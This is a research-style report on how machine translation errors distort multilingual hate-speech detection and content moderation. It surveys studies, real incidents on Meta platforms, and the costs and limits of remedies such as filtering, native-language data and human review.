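*HateMirage* (Kasu, Biradar and colleagues, 2026) may contain explanations based on translation errors. It collected 4,530 comments that spread hatred through false claims, many of them about Covid-19. GPT-4 translated the mixed Hindi and English comments into English, then wrote the target, intent and implication of each comment. Two reviewers checked 10% to 15% of each batch for accuracy, coherence and clarity. The published criteria do not include comparing the translation with the original, so a mistranslated target could have passed. There is no evidence of how often this happened, and GPT-4 may have translated most comments well.

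Developers can also avoid translated training data by asking a general-purpose model for an explanation. *HateXScore* (2026) grades explanations on whether they name the right group, quote relevant words and fit the verdict. It reports that GPT-4o identified the target almost perfectly in a Korean dataset. The false readings described above are therefore most likely where developers still train small models on translated data, or where a general-purpose model sees only a translation.

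### Would a moderator notice?

A fluent explanation can mislead people fairly easily, even in their own language. Wang, Hee and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating GPT-3 Generated Explanations for Hateful Content Moderation*, recruited 2,400 people in the US to judge 100 English tweets. GPT-3 wrote one explanation of why each tweet was hateful and another of why it was not, so at least one was usually wrong. The explanations led people to misjudge roughly 20% of the tweets. For harmless tweets, participants even found the explanation that the tweet was hateful slightly more persuasive than the correct one (3.4 against 3.0 out of 5, with the simplest prompt). Showing both explanations side by side reduced the risk of misleading people.

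These participants were crowd workers, and professional moderators may be harder to persuade. But the participants could read the tweets themselves. A moderator who doesn't know the language can compare the explanation only with the translation, and the two will agree if the system wrote the explanation from that translation.

Professional moderators seem to use explanations when they are specific. Calabrese, Neves and colleagues (2024), in *Explainability and Hate Speech*, found that structured explanations reduced moderators' decision time by 7.4%, while generic ones made no difference and were often ignored. A wrong explanation may therefore do little harm if it is vague. An explanation that names a group and states what the post implies is more useful, but probably also more dangerous if a mistranslation has changed either detail.

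### Rationales from native speakers

*X-MuTeST* (Rehman, Kasu and colleagues, 2026) translates a Hindi post as "Whoever feels offended, let them comment, dogs are allowed to bark." Native annotators highlighted "dogs", "to bark" and the phrase translated as "feels offended", a Hindi idiom about being stung by chilli. GPT-3.5, Llama 3.1 and a Mistral model all caught "dogs" but missed the other two, which the paper describes as very offensive in Hindi.

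The models read the post in Hindi, so mistranslation did not cause these omissions. But English rationales could not have supplied the missing knowledge, because "feels offended" is harmless in English and an annotator working from the translation would have no reason to highlight it.

Rehman and colleagues therefore had native speakers highlight words in 6,004 Hindi, 4,492 Telugu and 6,334 English posts. Three people marked each post. Their agreement was 61% to 80% at first. They marked the posts again after more guidance, and their chance-corrected agreement reached about 0.8. This makes the data consistent, though the extra guidance may have removed some genuine differences of opinion.

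The researchers used the highlights to train two older multilingual models, XLM-R and MuRIL, which is built for Indian languages. These models assign each word an attention weight, and the weights in a post add up to 1. For every highlighted word, training adds a penalty equal to the negative logarithm of its weight. A weight of 0.5 adds a penalty of about 0.7, while a weight of 0.05 adds about 3.0, so the model learns to give more weight to the words people marked. In the first stage of training, this penalty counted for 30% of the total penalty and errors in the labels for 70%.

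The table shows scores multiplied by 100. The last two columns use the same method to extract the important words, with and without training on the rationales.

| Language and model | Macro F1 for labels, without | With | F1 for highlights, without | With |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Telugu, XLM-R | 79.2 | 84.5 | 52.6 | 56.3 |
| Telugu, MuRIL | 85.9 | 87.3 | 55.8 | 57.5 |
| Hindi, XLM-R | 84.2 | 84.6 | 39.5 | 40.1 |
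| Hindi, MuRIL | 81.5 | 82.2 | 41.8 | 41.2 |

Native rationales clearly helped in Telugu, but in Hindi the gains were below 1 point and one score fell. With around 900 Hindi test posts, differences that small may be due to chance. The highlights improved most in English, by 7 to 8 points, so the benefit isn't limited to languages with little data.

The researchers' complete system adds a second stage of training and combines its highlights with Llama 3.1's. Its highlights scored 62.3 in Telugu and 43.4 in Hindi. Llama alone, with no training on the rationales, already scored 42.6 in Hindi, though it was far worse at deciding whether a post was hateful.

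*Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection* (2025), a study of Brazilian Portuguese, gives stronger support for training on native rationales. As the researchers gave the rationales more weight in training, a score for the model's overlap with the human highlights rose from 0.39 to 0.75, while classification performance stayed stable.

Neither study compares native rationales with projected ones, so the advantage of native data remains unmeasured. But the training method suggests why projection errors could matter. If a projected highlight fell on "every customer" instead of the insult, the same penalty would train the model to attend to the wrong words.

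### Explanations grounded in a vocabulary

A dictionary of offensive terms can also give a language model local knowledge. The Greek word "αδελφή" normally means "sister" or "nun" but is also a slur for gay men. Always translating it as "sister" would hide the slur, and a filter that always flagged it would remove posts about families.

Liartis, Kaldeli and colleagues (2026), in *Explain the Flag*, built separate vocabularies from Wiktionary of 3,904 English terms, 1,644 French and 288 Greek. Each entry describes a term's offensive and harmless meanings and the kind of group it targets. Experts checked every Greek entry but only a tenth of the English and French ones. When a post contains a listed term, a language model uses the entry to classify which meaning applies. A second check, which doesn't use the vocabulary, looks for other attacks on groups. If either check finds hate speech, the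 system flags the post and explains why.

To test the system, 18 people from online safety and digital rights organisations labelled 1,600 tweets and rated the explanations from 1 to 5. These are the results with Claude Sonnet 3.7, taking the majority label as correct.

| | English | French | Greek |
|---|---|---|---|
| F1 without the vocabulary | 0.84 | 0.91 | 0.81 |
| F1 with the vocabulary | 0.90 | 0.93 | 0.83 |
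| Rating for content | 4.24 | 4.45 | 3.35 |
| Rating for fluency | 4.66 | 4.65 | 4.12 |

The vocabulary improved detection in all three languages, though only slightly in French and Greek. It helped smaller Llama-based models more in French (from 0.67 to 0.81) and Greek (from 0.80 to 0.84), but not in English. Large models have probably already learned most common slurs, so a vocabulary should be most useful for rare or new ones, which a test of this size would seldom include.

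The Greek explanations read well but were noticeably less accurate or relevant. One reason is that the majority judged a quarter of the tweets Claude flagged in Greek not to be hate speech, yet the system still wrote a justification for each. Raters also said that some explanations exaggerated how toxic a tweet was. Greek raters may simply have been stricter, but the ratings fit the concern that fluency is a poor guide to whether an explanation is right.

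Liartis and colleagues do not report ratings for explanations written without the vocabulary, so their experiment shows that the vocabulary helps a system find hate speech, but not that it makes the explanations more accurate.

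## What harm have translation errors done on real platforms?

Journalists, users and an appeals body have documented incidents that show what happens to people whose posts are misread, and to people attacked in posts that go undetected. Tests on datasets only count wrong verdicts. The five incidents below all took place on Facebook or Instagram, both owned by Meta (called Facebook until 2021). In each, the known effect was on people who read or relied on a translation, and none is a documented case of a classifier misreading one.

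| Year | Original meaning | Translation | Who read or relied on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | "Good morning" (Arabic) | "Attack them" in Hebrew, "hurt them" in English | Israeli police |
| 2018 | A call to kill all Rohingya in Myanmar (Burmese) | "I shouldn't have a rainbow in Myanmar" | Users reading in English |
| 2020 | Something is wrong with the mindset of "those male Muslims" (Burmese, disputed) | Something is wrong with Muslims psychologically | Facebook, when it removed the post |
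| 2021 | Swearing about the Chinese state (Burmese) | Swearing about Chinese people | Four Facebook reviewers |
| 2023 | "Palestinian", a flag emoji and "praise be to God" (English and Arabic) | "Praise be to god, Palestinian terrorists are fighting for their freedom" | Visitors to Instagram profiles |

### Translations that readers saw

*Why Facebook is losing the war on hate speech in Myanmar*, a Reuters investigation (Stecklow, 2018), found more than 1,000 posts, comments and pornographic images attacking the Rohingya minority and other Muslims. One post from August 2017 used a slur for the Rohingya and told readers to kill every one they saw. A new Facebook feature that translated Burmese posts into English turned it into a sentence about a rainbow, with no threat, insult or mention of the group.

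There is no sign that this translation affected Facebook's own detection. A company official told Reuters that its automated systems had difficulty with Burmese script itself because of the way computers often displayed the fonts, which made slurs hard to identify. But the English version would have given a classifier nothing to flag, and a user who could read only English nothing to report.

Facebook switched off its Burmese translation feature on 28 August 2018, 13 days after the investigation appeared. A spokeswoman said the article and user feedback had prompted the decision, according to a follow-up report in The Fiji Times. Switching the feature off stopped the misleading translations but did not help Facebook find hateful posts.

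Some 700,000 Rohingya had fled a military crackdown and ethnic violence in Myanmar within a year. The News International's *FB removes Burmese translation feature after Reuters report* quotes United Nations investigators who called Facebook "a useful instrument for those seeking to spread hate". Bad English translations probably caused very little of this harm, since the people spreading hatred in Burmese, and most of those it reached, could read the originals.

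Instagram's error instead added abuse that wasn't in the original text. In October 2023, users found that the "see translation" button inserted the word "terrorist" into some profiles that combined "Palestinian", the flag and the Arabic phrase. A TikTok user called ytkingkhan, who is not Palestinian, put the combination in his own profile after a friend noticed the problem, and got the translation shown in the table. He then tried the Arabic phrase alone, which Instagram translated correctly as "Thank God", 404 Media reported.

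His test suggests that the Arabic phrase was not enough to cause the error, though it can't show whether the word "Palestinian" or the flag triggered it. A system might behave this way if it had learned from text in which "Palestinian" and "terrorists" often appear together, but that is a guess. Meta apologised for "inappropriate Arabic translations" and said it had fixed the problem. Six days later, the company had not explained the cause, according to 404 Media.

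Instagram's first correction shortened the sentence but left "Palestinian terrorists" in it. The user estimated that the error was up for about three hours before a proper fix, Futurism reported. He based this on the times of his own posts, so the error may have begun earlier. During that time, people who had written a religious phrase and a nationality appeared to be praising terrorists. This harmed their reputations, but no harm to their accounts is documented.

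Meta normally required its systems to be 80% certain before they removed an inflammatory comment on an Instagram post. According to the Middle East Institute, a think tank in Washington, around this time Meta lowered the threshold to 40% for Israel, Lebanon, Syria, Egypt and the Palestinian territories, and then to 25% for the Palestinian territories alone. A comment that a classifier rated 30% likely to break the rules would then be removed in the Palestinian territories but stay up in Egypt. This decision is easy to confuse with the translation error, but it was separate, and it would remove more harmless comments even if Meta translated nothing.

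### An arrest over a greeting

In October 2017 a Palestinian construction worker posted a photograph on Facebook of himself leaning against a bulldozer at the Israeli settlement in the West Bank where he worked, with the caption "good morning" in Arabic. Israeli police arrested him on suspicion of incitement and released him within hours, once they realised their mistake.

Magid (2017) writes in *Israeli police arrest Palestinian for 'good morning' Facebook post* that the officers relied on an automatic translation. A police spokeswoman confirmed the arrest, the suspicion and the release. Other details come from the Israeli newspaper Haaretz, which reported that no Arabic-speaking officer had read the post before the arrest. The police would neither confirm nor deny Haaretz's account, according to Arab News' *'Good morning' Facebook post leads to arrest of Palestinian* (2017).

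It isn't clear how Facebook's system arrived at "attack them". According to Gizmodo, Arabic speakers told Haaretz that the version of the caption in Latin letters was not a real Arabic word but could look like the verb "to hurt". *"Good morning" considered dangerous*, a post on the linguistics blog Language Log, calls this description puzzling.

The Hebrew and English translations were both threatening, but their agreement was weak evidence because both came from Facebook's service and may have shared a single error. An officer who compared them might still have felt more confident that the post was a threat. The bulldozer may also have made the caption look more like a plan. An Arabic speaker could have caught the mistake by reading the original.

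This is the most serious documented consequence for an individual among the five, and content moderation played no part in it. The police made an arrest based on a translation that Facebook had provided as a convenience for readers.

### Two Burmese posts before the Oversight Board

The other two cases concern posts that Facebook removed. Both went to the Oversight Board, a body the company set up in 2020 to review its moderation decisions.

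The first post (case 2020-002-FB-UA) appeared in a Facebook group on 29 October 2020, with two photographs of a Syrian toddler who had drowned in 2015 on the way to Europe. Its author asked why Muslims had responded so little to China's treatment of the Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim people, compared with the killings in France. The post also said that something was wrong with either Muslims or Muslim men. The translation was disputed, so the Oversight Board's summary gives both versions.

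"Something is wrong with Muslims psychologically" is a claim about all Muslims. The Oversight Board adopted a narrower translation, "those male Muslims have something wrong in their mindset", which could refer to the men whose reactions the author had been discussing. The Board read the post as commentary on inconsistent reactions to events in two countries. In *Myanmar post about Muslims*, it overturned the removal in January 2021, concluding that the post might be offensive but was not hate speech.

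In *Facebook Oversight Board ‘Bent Over Backwards’ to Protect Anti-Muslim Hate* (2021), Muslim Advocates called the distinction over wording absurd and the post dangerous. According to KrASIA's *Facebook's oversight board reverses Muslim-related hate speech takedown in Myanmar*, the Board itself considered Facebook's caution understandable, given the history of violence against Muslims in Myanmar and an election the following month.

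The case is weak evidence of harm from mistranslation, because the sentence disparages Muslim men even in the Board's translation, and the verdict also depended on the rest of the post.

The second case (2021-007-FB-UA) is clearer. In April 2021, two months after the military coup in Myanmar, a user posted about how to cut off the army's funding and proposed giving tax revenue to a group of legislators who opposed the coup. The user also swore about China's policy in Hong Kong. The post had about half a million views and no user reported it, but Facebook removed it as hate speech against Chinese people.

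Burmese uses the same word for a country and its people, so a translator has to decide from context which is meant. Facebook's moderators read a phrase in one post as "fucking Chinese", according to Digital Watch's *Facebook Oversight Board orders the platform to restore post*. The Oversight Board found that the phrase was aimed at the Chinese state and ordered Facebook to restore the post, because swearing at a government is not hate speech.

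Engadget's *Facebook's Oversight Board orders a post criticizing the Myanmar coup to be restored* reports that Facebook's translation misled four reviewers. If all four depended on the same reading, their agreement added little assurance. The post's author had asked on appeal for a reviewer who understood the language. The Board ordered Facebook to restore the post, but an appeal takes time, and a proposal for resisting a coup is most useful in the weeks after it.

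### Why incidents don't give a rate

These cases show that translation errors happen on real platforms and that people can lose their liberty, their reputation or a political platform as a result. We can't tell from them how often this happens, because nobody outside the company knows how many translations were correct or how many similar errors went unnoticed.

Even a service that gets only one post in a million dangerously wrong would make 1,000 dangerous errors a day if it translated a billion posts a day. That is more than enough for an occasional news story. A service with an error rate 100 times higher might lead to about the same number of stories, because journalists would find only a few of its errors too.

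The errors that become news are also unusual. A death threat that becomes a rainbow in translation is absurd enough to report, unlike a cruder insult softened to "What bad people!", which is one of the examples Usman and colleagues found. Translations that add abuse are also easier to discover, because the person they misrepresent has a reason to complain, while the victim of a hateful post that stays up may never learn that translation played a part.

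Classifier errors are even harder to document, because outsiders can see whether a post is still up but not what text the classifier received. So the fact that none of these five cases involves a classifier isn't evidence that classifiers handle bad translations well.

### Meta's move to AI moderation

In March 2026, Meta (2026) announced that it would deploy more advanced AI for moderation over the next few years and rely less on outside contractors. It said the new systems work in languages spoken by 98% of people online, compared with around 80 languages before, and can adapt to slang, regional code words and "cultural nuance". Meta did not say in the announcement whether the systems process every language directly or translate some posts first.

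If the systems work as described, they could prevent errors like those in Myanmar. But covering a language doesn't guarantee accuracy in it, and even 98% coverage leaves out more than 100 million people if over five billion are online.

The published results do not usefully test the claim that AI can find cultural and linguistic "nuances". Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) reports that the systems caught more than twice as much sexual solicitation as human reviewers, with over 60% fewer mistakes. It also gives results for scams and impersonation, but none for hate speech. Its example of finding nuances is a fake sporting goods shop, which the system recognised by a real logo, unusually low prices and a suspicious web address. Detecting such shops is useful, but the example does not show whether the system would understand a Burmese insult.

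Meta says it compares each system's decisions with those of its most experienced reviewers and deploys the system only if it consistently does better than current methods. How well this works for a small language depends on who those reviewers are. If they had misread the post about the coup, as four of their colleagues did in 2021, a system that made the same mistake would have passed the test.

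By June 2026, AI was already doing half of Meta's content review, according to *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI* (Hutchinson, 2026). APC, a civil-society network, notes in *Meta’s AI ambitions and platform integrity in South Asia* that Meta had announced 8,000 job cuts in May, including in the teams that deal with abuse. It warns that weaker safeguards will hurt people most in countries where online abuse has already led to persecution offline.

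*Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Dupré, 2026) summarises the account that Meta employees gave The Guardian in November. They called the result "a mess" and said that the AI systems struggle with nuance, particularly outside English, and often remove posts that should stay up. Some teams had shrunk to half their former size, and users found it harder to get mistakes corrected. The employees did not attribute the errors to translation, and a system that reads posts in their original language can make the same errors.

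Meta rejected the criticism. It said that in its latest tests the newer systems made 13% fewer mistakes than humans on average and found 10% more violations. Meta gave no figures by language, so it didn't answer the employees' complaint about languages other than English.

Both sides could be right. Suppose humans make a million decisions, 50,000 of them in smaller languages, and get 5% wrong in every language. Suppose also that the AI makes twice as many mistakes as the humans in the smaller languages.

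| | Human mistakes | AI mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| 950,000 decisions in major languages | 47,500 | 38,500 |
| 50,000 decisions in smaller languages | 2,500 | 5,000 |
| Total | 50,000 | 43,500 |

The AI still makes 13% fewer mistakes overall. There is no evidence that Meta's results follow this pattern, but the average Meta published doesn't rule it out.

Meta's regular reports have the same limitation. For the third quarter of 2025, the company said it had wrongly removed less than 0.1% of all content on Facebook and Instagram. That share is so small because most posts are never candidates for removal. Of the posts Meta did remove, more than 90% on Facebook and 87% on Instagram broke the rules, according to figures quoted by Social Media Today, so up to one removal in ten on Facebook was a mistake. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) adds that the rate stayed about the same in the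 next quarter, apart from a bug that briefly more than doubled the number of false positives. None of these figures is broken down by language or shows how many errors involved translation.

The company has collected more specific error rates in the past. In *Automated Moderation Is Here to Stay*, written for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, York and McSherry (2026) recall that documents leaked by the whistleblower Frances Haugen included an error rate for the company's terrorism-detection algorithms. That rate was for classifiers, not translation, but it suggests that the main obstacle may be publishing error rates rather than measuring them.

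In March, the Oversight Board's co-chairs, Aswad, Carozza and colleagues, wrote in *Meta’s Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale* that Meta's new systems could improve moderation in low-resource languages. They also warned that AI still struggles with sarcasm, humour and coded language, and urged Meta to publish test results showing how its models perform across cultures and conflict zones.

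On 1 October the Oversight Board announced research into how platforms can use language models for moderation while respecting human rights (*Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation*, 2026). In one response, CyberWell (2026), a nonprofit that campaigns against online antisemitism, argued that coded terms and manipulation of meaning across languages can make hateful posts look harmless to a system that lacks context. CyberWell's evidence consists of examples, which add to the known failures but don't show how common they are. Meta still gave only averages when it answered its employees' criticism in November, eight months after the co-chairs' request.

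## Which remedies work, and what do they cost?

To deal with translation errors, developers can discard bad translations before training a classifier, improve the translator, use a model that reads the original post, collect labelled posts in the target language, or ask a person to check doubtful verdicts. Each approach reduces some errors and leaves others, and some of the cheaper ones help least in the languages with the least data.

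### Filtering translated examples

Filtering removes translated posts that have lost their abuse but are still labelled "hateful", before a classifier can learn from them. Korre, Muti and Barrón-Cedeño (2024), in *The Challenges of Creating a Parallel Multilingual Hate Speech Corpus*, explored how far software could do this without bilingual readers. They put 1,000 English tweets labelled as hate speech through four steps:

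1. A commercial service, ModernMT, translated each tweet into Greek and Italian.
2. The same service translated the results back into English.
3. Software compared the wording and meaning of each back-translation with the original.
4. Classifiers built on multilingual BERT gave every version a toxicity score from 0 to 1.

A tweet passed the filter if the toxicity scores of its translation and back-translation were both within a set limit of the original's. Of the 1,000 tweets, 141 passed with a limit of 0.1, 333 with 0.2, and 611 with 0.3. The researchers chose 0.2, which discards two-thirds of the data. Their concern that a stricter limit might admit poor translations was mistaken, because every tweet that passes at 0.1 also passes at 0.2.

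The back-translations scored an average of 0.96 for meaning, where 1 is a perfect match. Nearly every tweet scored above 0.8, though, and the measure hardly separates good translations from bad ones. Overlap in wording was much lower, at 0.36 for Greek and 0.39 for Italian.

The toxicity scores depended heavily on the classifier. The table shows the average scores from three classifiers, each trained on one language, and from one classifier trained on all three languages.

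| Version of the tweets | Separate classifiers | Single classifier |
|---|---|---|
| English original | 0.54 | 0.46 |
| Greek translation | 0.37 | 0.39 |
| Italian translation | 0.37 | 0.49 |
| Greek translated back into English | 0.50 | 0.42 |
| Italian translated back into English | 0.67 | 0.43 |

When each language has its own classifier, toxicity seems to fall in translation and rise again in back-translation. Korre and colleagues suggest that back-translation may restore it. A simpler explanation is that the English classifier gives higher scores than the other two, since each was trained on a different dataset. When a single classifier scores every version, the changes are smaller, and the Italian versions even score as more toxic than the originals. That classifier is also unreliable, because it gave an average score of only 0.46 to a set of tweets that had all been labelled as hate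 speech by people. A hateful tweet that it scored at 0.1 in every version would pass the filter, even though the classifier had detected hardly any abuse in it.

Two of the researchers, one a native speaker of Greek and the other of Italian, then read 60 of the 333 tweets that had passed. The tweets had generally kept their meaning, but grammatical errors were common. The paper concludes, without giving a count, that only a few examples kept their meaning and toxicity without such errors. The researchers did not train a classifier on the filtered tweets, so the benefit to detection is unknown.

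Back-translation can also hide an error, because the second translation may reverse it. In one tweet, "looking" described the target's appearance, but the Italian translation used "cercando", which means "looking for". The back-translation still scored 0.97 for meaning, probably because "cercando" turns back into "looking". Another tweet contained an English slur for Mexican people, which ModernMT left in English in the Italian version. An untranslated word comes back unchanged, so it doesn't lower the score even if Italian readers wouldn't understand it. The Tamil translations of Singlish posts, which scored best on back-translation and worst with human raters, may have had the same problem. Back-translation can also make a good translation look bad, because the second translation adds errors of its own, as Al Sahili and colleagues point out.

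The filter's other weakness is that it tends to discard the examples classifiers most need. A plain death threat keeps its meaning in most languages and is likely to pass. Abuse that relies on a local slur, idiom or allusion is the hardest to detect, and it is more likely to fail. Losing some American abuse may not harm a Greek classifier much, since few Greeks insult Mexicans online. But the filter can't replace it with Greek abuse, so the classifier learns mainly from insults that are much the same everywhere.

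Some developers compare the translation directly with the original instead of translating it back first. *SmurfCat at PAN 2024 TextDetox* (2024) describes an entry in a competition on rewriting toxic text in neutral words. The team translated English examples with Google's service, kept those that a multilingual model scored as close enough in meaning, and used a classifier to check that toxic sentences were still toxic. Many sentences had changed from toxic to neutral or the reverse. The team kept 40,500 pairs of toxic and neutral sentences across the languages and discarded the most from Amharic. *The Tatoxa System for Text Detoxification in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) describes a similar check of meaning, but not of toxicity, on examples translated from Russian into Tatar, which left 38,380 pairs.

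These checks take little compute, but their reliability depends on how well the models handle Amharic or Tatar. A model that handles Amharic poorly may reject good translations and accept bad ones. Filtering therefore tends to be least reliable, and to leave the least data, in languages that had little data to begin with.

### Improving the translator

A platform that translates posts before checking them can't filter out the ones that are hard to translate, so it needs a better translator. In *Translate, then Detect*, fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B for translation reduced refusals in all 17 languages and raised AUC in 11, mostly languages with plenty of text available.

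The paper warns that fine-tuning can make detection worse in low-resource languages. That may be true, but AUC was below 0.5 for most of the low-resource languages in the study, possibly because the labels were reversed. If they were, a drop in AUC after fine-tuning the translator would mean that detection had improved. The warning needs testing on other data before anyone decides against fine-tuning for these languages.

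Asking a language model to keep the original tone costs almost nothing, but neither the Urdu study by Kara-Isitt and colleagues nor *Toxicity-Aware Few-Shot Prompting for Low-Resource Singlish Translation* shows how much softening this prevents.

Other work has focused on abuse that translators add. Costa-jussà and colleagues trained translation systems for eight language pairs after removing sentence pairs in which one side contained more toxic words than the other. This eliminated most of the toxicity they had detected in the translations and made little difference to overall quality. For comparison, they also trained systems without any sentence pairs that contained toxic words, and those systems produced the least toxicity. Such systems would be useless for moderation, because a translator trained without insults is unlikely to translate them properly.

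*Seamless* (2023), a Meta paper on speech translation, describes a correction that needs no retraining. Software checks each translation for toxic words. If it finds any, it checks the original too, and if the original is clean, the system translates the sentence again with those words banned. This should prevent some false positives, such as a profile flagged because the translation added the word "terrorist". But the correction does not apply when the original is toxic, so it can't prevent translations from softening hateful text.

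A developer could reverse the check and retranslate any toxic text whose translation comes out clean. That would require a classifier that recognises abuse in the original language, and a platform with a good one would have less reason to translate.

### Reading the original post

A model that reads posts in their original language avoids all translation errors, including refusals and softening. General-purpose language models can do this without labelled examples, and in the experiments on memes and on abuse of LGBTQIA+ people, they usually did better on originals than on translations. *CulturALL* (2026) reports a similar effect outside hate speech. Its questions depend on local knowledge, and translating them into English lowered accuracy by about 8 percentage points, to 36.4%. The paper's hypothesis is that translation dilutes the cultural context.

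The evidence is mixed on which language developers should use for the instructions. Wang and colleagues conclude that instructions in the language of the meme significantly improve detection, but their results vary by model. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen 2.5-VL did about equally well with English and native instructions. InstructBLIP, a weaker model, improved a lot with native ones. GPT-4o mini did worse on average when it had no examples, because it flagged memes for containing slang or aggressive words even when the context was harmless or sarcastic.

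English instructions beat Arabic ones in 34 of 40 comparisons on the Arabic comments in *What Majority Labels Hide*. Ghorbanpour, Dementieva and Fraser (2025) tested eight non-English languages in *Can Prompting LLMs Unlock Hate Speech Detection across Languages?* and found that different languages benefit from different prompts. Developers who keep the post in its original language can therefore reasonably write the instructions in English, but they should test both languages.

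Adding local examples to the prompt looks more dependable. It helped in 35 of 40 comparisons in the Arabic study. In the meme study, native speakers chose one culturally representative example for each label, and the researchers report that this improved detection. Choosing two or three examples takes much less work than labelling a training set. But so few examples can't teach a model hundreds of slurs. A curated vocabulary may work better for that.

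Giving a model the original text doesn't help if the model handles the language very poorly, as GPT-4o did with Urdu in Latin letters. It also doesn't ensure that the model applies local standards, as GPT-5.6 Terra's verdicts on religious advice in Arabic showed.

### Collecting native examples

Labelled posts that people wrote in the target language contain the slurs, targets and phrasing that translated data lacks. *Data-Efficient Strategies for Expanding Hate Speech Detection into Under-Resourced Languages* (2022) concluded that classifiers need at least a small amount of such data, and that training on English data first can partly make up for having little of it.

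Ghorbanpour, Dementieva and Fraser (2025), in *Data-Efficient Hate Speech Detection via Cross-Lingual Nearest Neighbor Retrieval*, give a clearer idea of how much labelled data is enough. They studied Arabic, French, German, Hindi, Italian, Portuguese, Spanish and Turkish, and treated each as if it had only a few labelled posts. For each language, they searched a pool of about 266,000 labelled posts, two-thirds of them English, for those closest in meaning to the few they had, leaving out any in the target language. They then trained a multilingual model on the original and retrieved posts together.

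The table shows macro F1 multiplied by 100, averaged here over the eight languages.

| Native posts | Native posts only | With 2,000 borrowed posts | With 20,000 borrowed posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 49.8 | 62.1 | 61.8 |
| 200 | 66.5 | 67.9 | 67.2 |
| 2,000 | 71.0 | 72.4 | 71.0 |

Adding borrowed posts raised the score by about 12 points when there were only 20 native posts, and by about 1 point when there were 200. With 2,000 native posts, the larger set of borrowed posts added nothing. Going from 20 native posts to 200 raised the score by nearly 17 points, more than adding 20,000 borrowed posts did. In five of the eight languages, 200 native posts alone scored higher than 20 native posts combined with 20,000 borrowed ones.

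The exceptions were French, Hindi and Portuguese. French scores stayed between 47 and 56 however many posts of either kind the researchers used, so more data doesn't always help. The problem there may be the labels or the test.

The researchers did not translate the borrowed posts, so the experiment is only indirect evidence about translated data. Translation might have made the borrowed posts more useful, as it did in Finnish. There seems to be no experiment that increases the number of native posts until they match a large translated set. In the closest one, by Khullar and colleagues, adding translated posts to 100 native hateful posts helped very little in Hindi and Vietnamese. These results suggest that a few hundred native posts can be more useful than thousands from elsewhere, and that translated data is most useful to a developer who has no native posts.

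Developers who add training data from other languages should choose those languages carefully. When Bokaei and colleagues repeated their 14-language experiment with two of Google's Gemma models, training on all the languages together again lowered the scores for four languages, by 9 to 14 points. Training on clusters of languages again raised scores, by a little over 2 points on average.

Collecting native data mainly takes people's time. For the dataset in *What Majority Labels Hide*, the researchers collected 77,603 comments from 68 YouTube videos and selected 6,731 for labelling. They needed three pilot rounds to find nine suitable annotators. In the first round they accepted anyone who lived in the right country, but some people's labels differed markedly from everyone else's, so they tightened the requirements.

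With three annotators per comment, the dataset took about 20,000 judgments. At an assumed 30 seconds each, that is nearly 170 hours of work, not counting the pilots or the guidelines. Labelling 200 posts the same way would take only 5 hours. Those posts could serve as a test set, which a developer needs in order to tell whether any of the other remedies works on native posts, but they couldn't then also be used for training. Labelling has to be repeated as slang changes, and it exposes annotators to abusive posts.

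A language model can do the labelling more cheaply. For *ToxiREX*, Schouten, Markov and Vossen (2026) gathered Reddit comments in six languages from discussions of major events. GPT-4o labelled 125,000 of them for training, and native speakers labelled just under 3,000 for testing. Because people wrote the comments in their own languages, the data keeps local slang and targets that translation might lose.

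However, the accuracy of the labels depends on how well GPT-4o understands the text. GPT-4o also selected the discussions, keeping the roughly 10% that it considered toxic, so abuse that it doesn't recognise may be missing from the dataset. The method doesn't solve the shortage of text in smaller languages either, since about 72% of the comments are in English and less than 2% are in Arabic.

### Sending disagreements to a speaker of the language

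A platform can also classify both the original post and its translation, and send the post to someone who reads the language if the results differ. This can catch an insult that the translator softened, added or refused to translate, if the model classifies the original correctly. It can also catch posts that the model misclassifies in the original language but classifies correctly in English.

The workload could be very large. In the Urdu study, translation changed the label for about 16% of posts with the two most consistent models. At that rate, a platform that receives a million Urdu posts a day would send about 160,000 to reviewers. If each review took 30 seconds, the platform would need about 1,330 hours of reviewing a day, or about 190 people working seven hours each. Each day's reviewing would take about eight times as much work as labelling the whole Arabic dataset.

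The true figure would probably be lower. The Urdu posts came from datasets built to study abuse and emotion, while most posts on a platform are harmless in any language and should get the same verdict both times. A platform that removes both hateful and offensive posts could also ignore changes from one label to the other. It could start with the most viewed posts, which would have put the post about Myanmar's coup, with half a million views, near the front of the queue.

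Reviewers would have to read the original text, because those who rely on the translation can repeat its mistakes. Even then they may disagree, as local annotators did when they split two to one on a third of the Arabic comments about women.

The larger problem is that the two verdicts can agree and both be wrong. For example, a model that hasn't learned the coded meaning of "madoadoa" will probably flag neither the Swahili post nor a translation that renders the word as "spots".

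A small random check would show how serious this is. In about 8 hours, Urdu speakers could read 1,000 of the 840,000 posts on which the verdicts agreed. If they found 10 hateful posts that the system had passed, the best estimate would be 8,400 such posts a day, with a plausible range of roughly 4,000 to 15,000. The platform could use that estimate to decide whether to spend its money on reviewing disagreements or on a better classifier, although the check itself would miss most of the hateful posts.

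The remedies address different errors, so a platform may need more than one.

| Remedy | Errors it can reduce | Errors it leaves | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering translated examples | Wrong labels in training data | Missing local slurs and targets | Lost examples, especially culturally specific ones |
| Improving the translator | Refusals and added abuse, perhaps softening | Words with no counterpart, differences in culture | Fine-tuning, though prompts are nearly free |
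| Reading the original | All translation errors | Gaps in the model's knowledge of the language and culture | Running a capable model on every post |
| Collecting native examples | Missing slurs and targets, translationese | New slang, disputed labels | Native speakers' time, repeated as slang changes |
| Reviewing disagreements | Errors that affect only one of the two verdicts | Errors that affect both | Daily work by speakers of each language |
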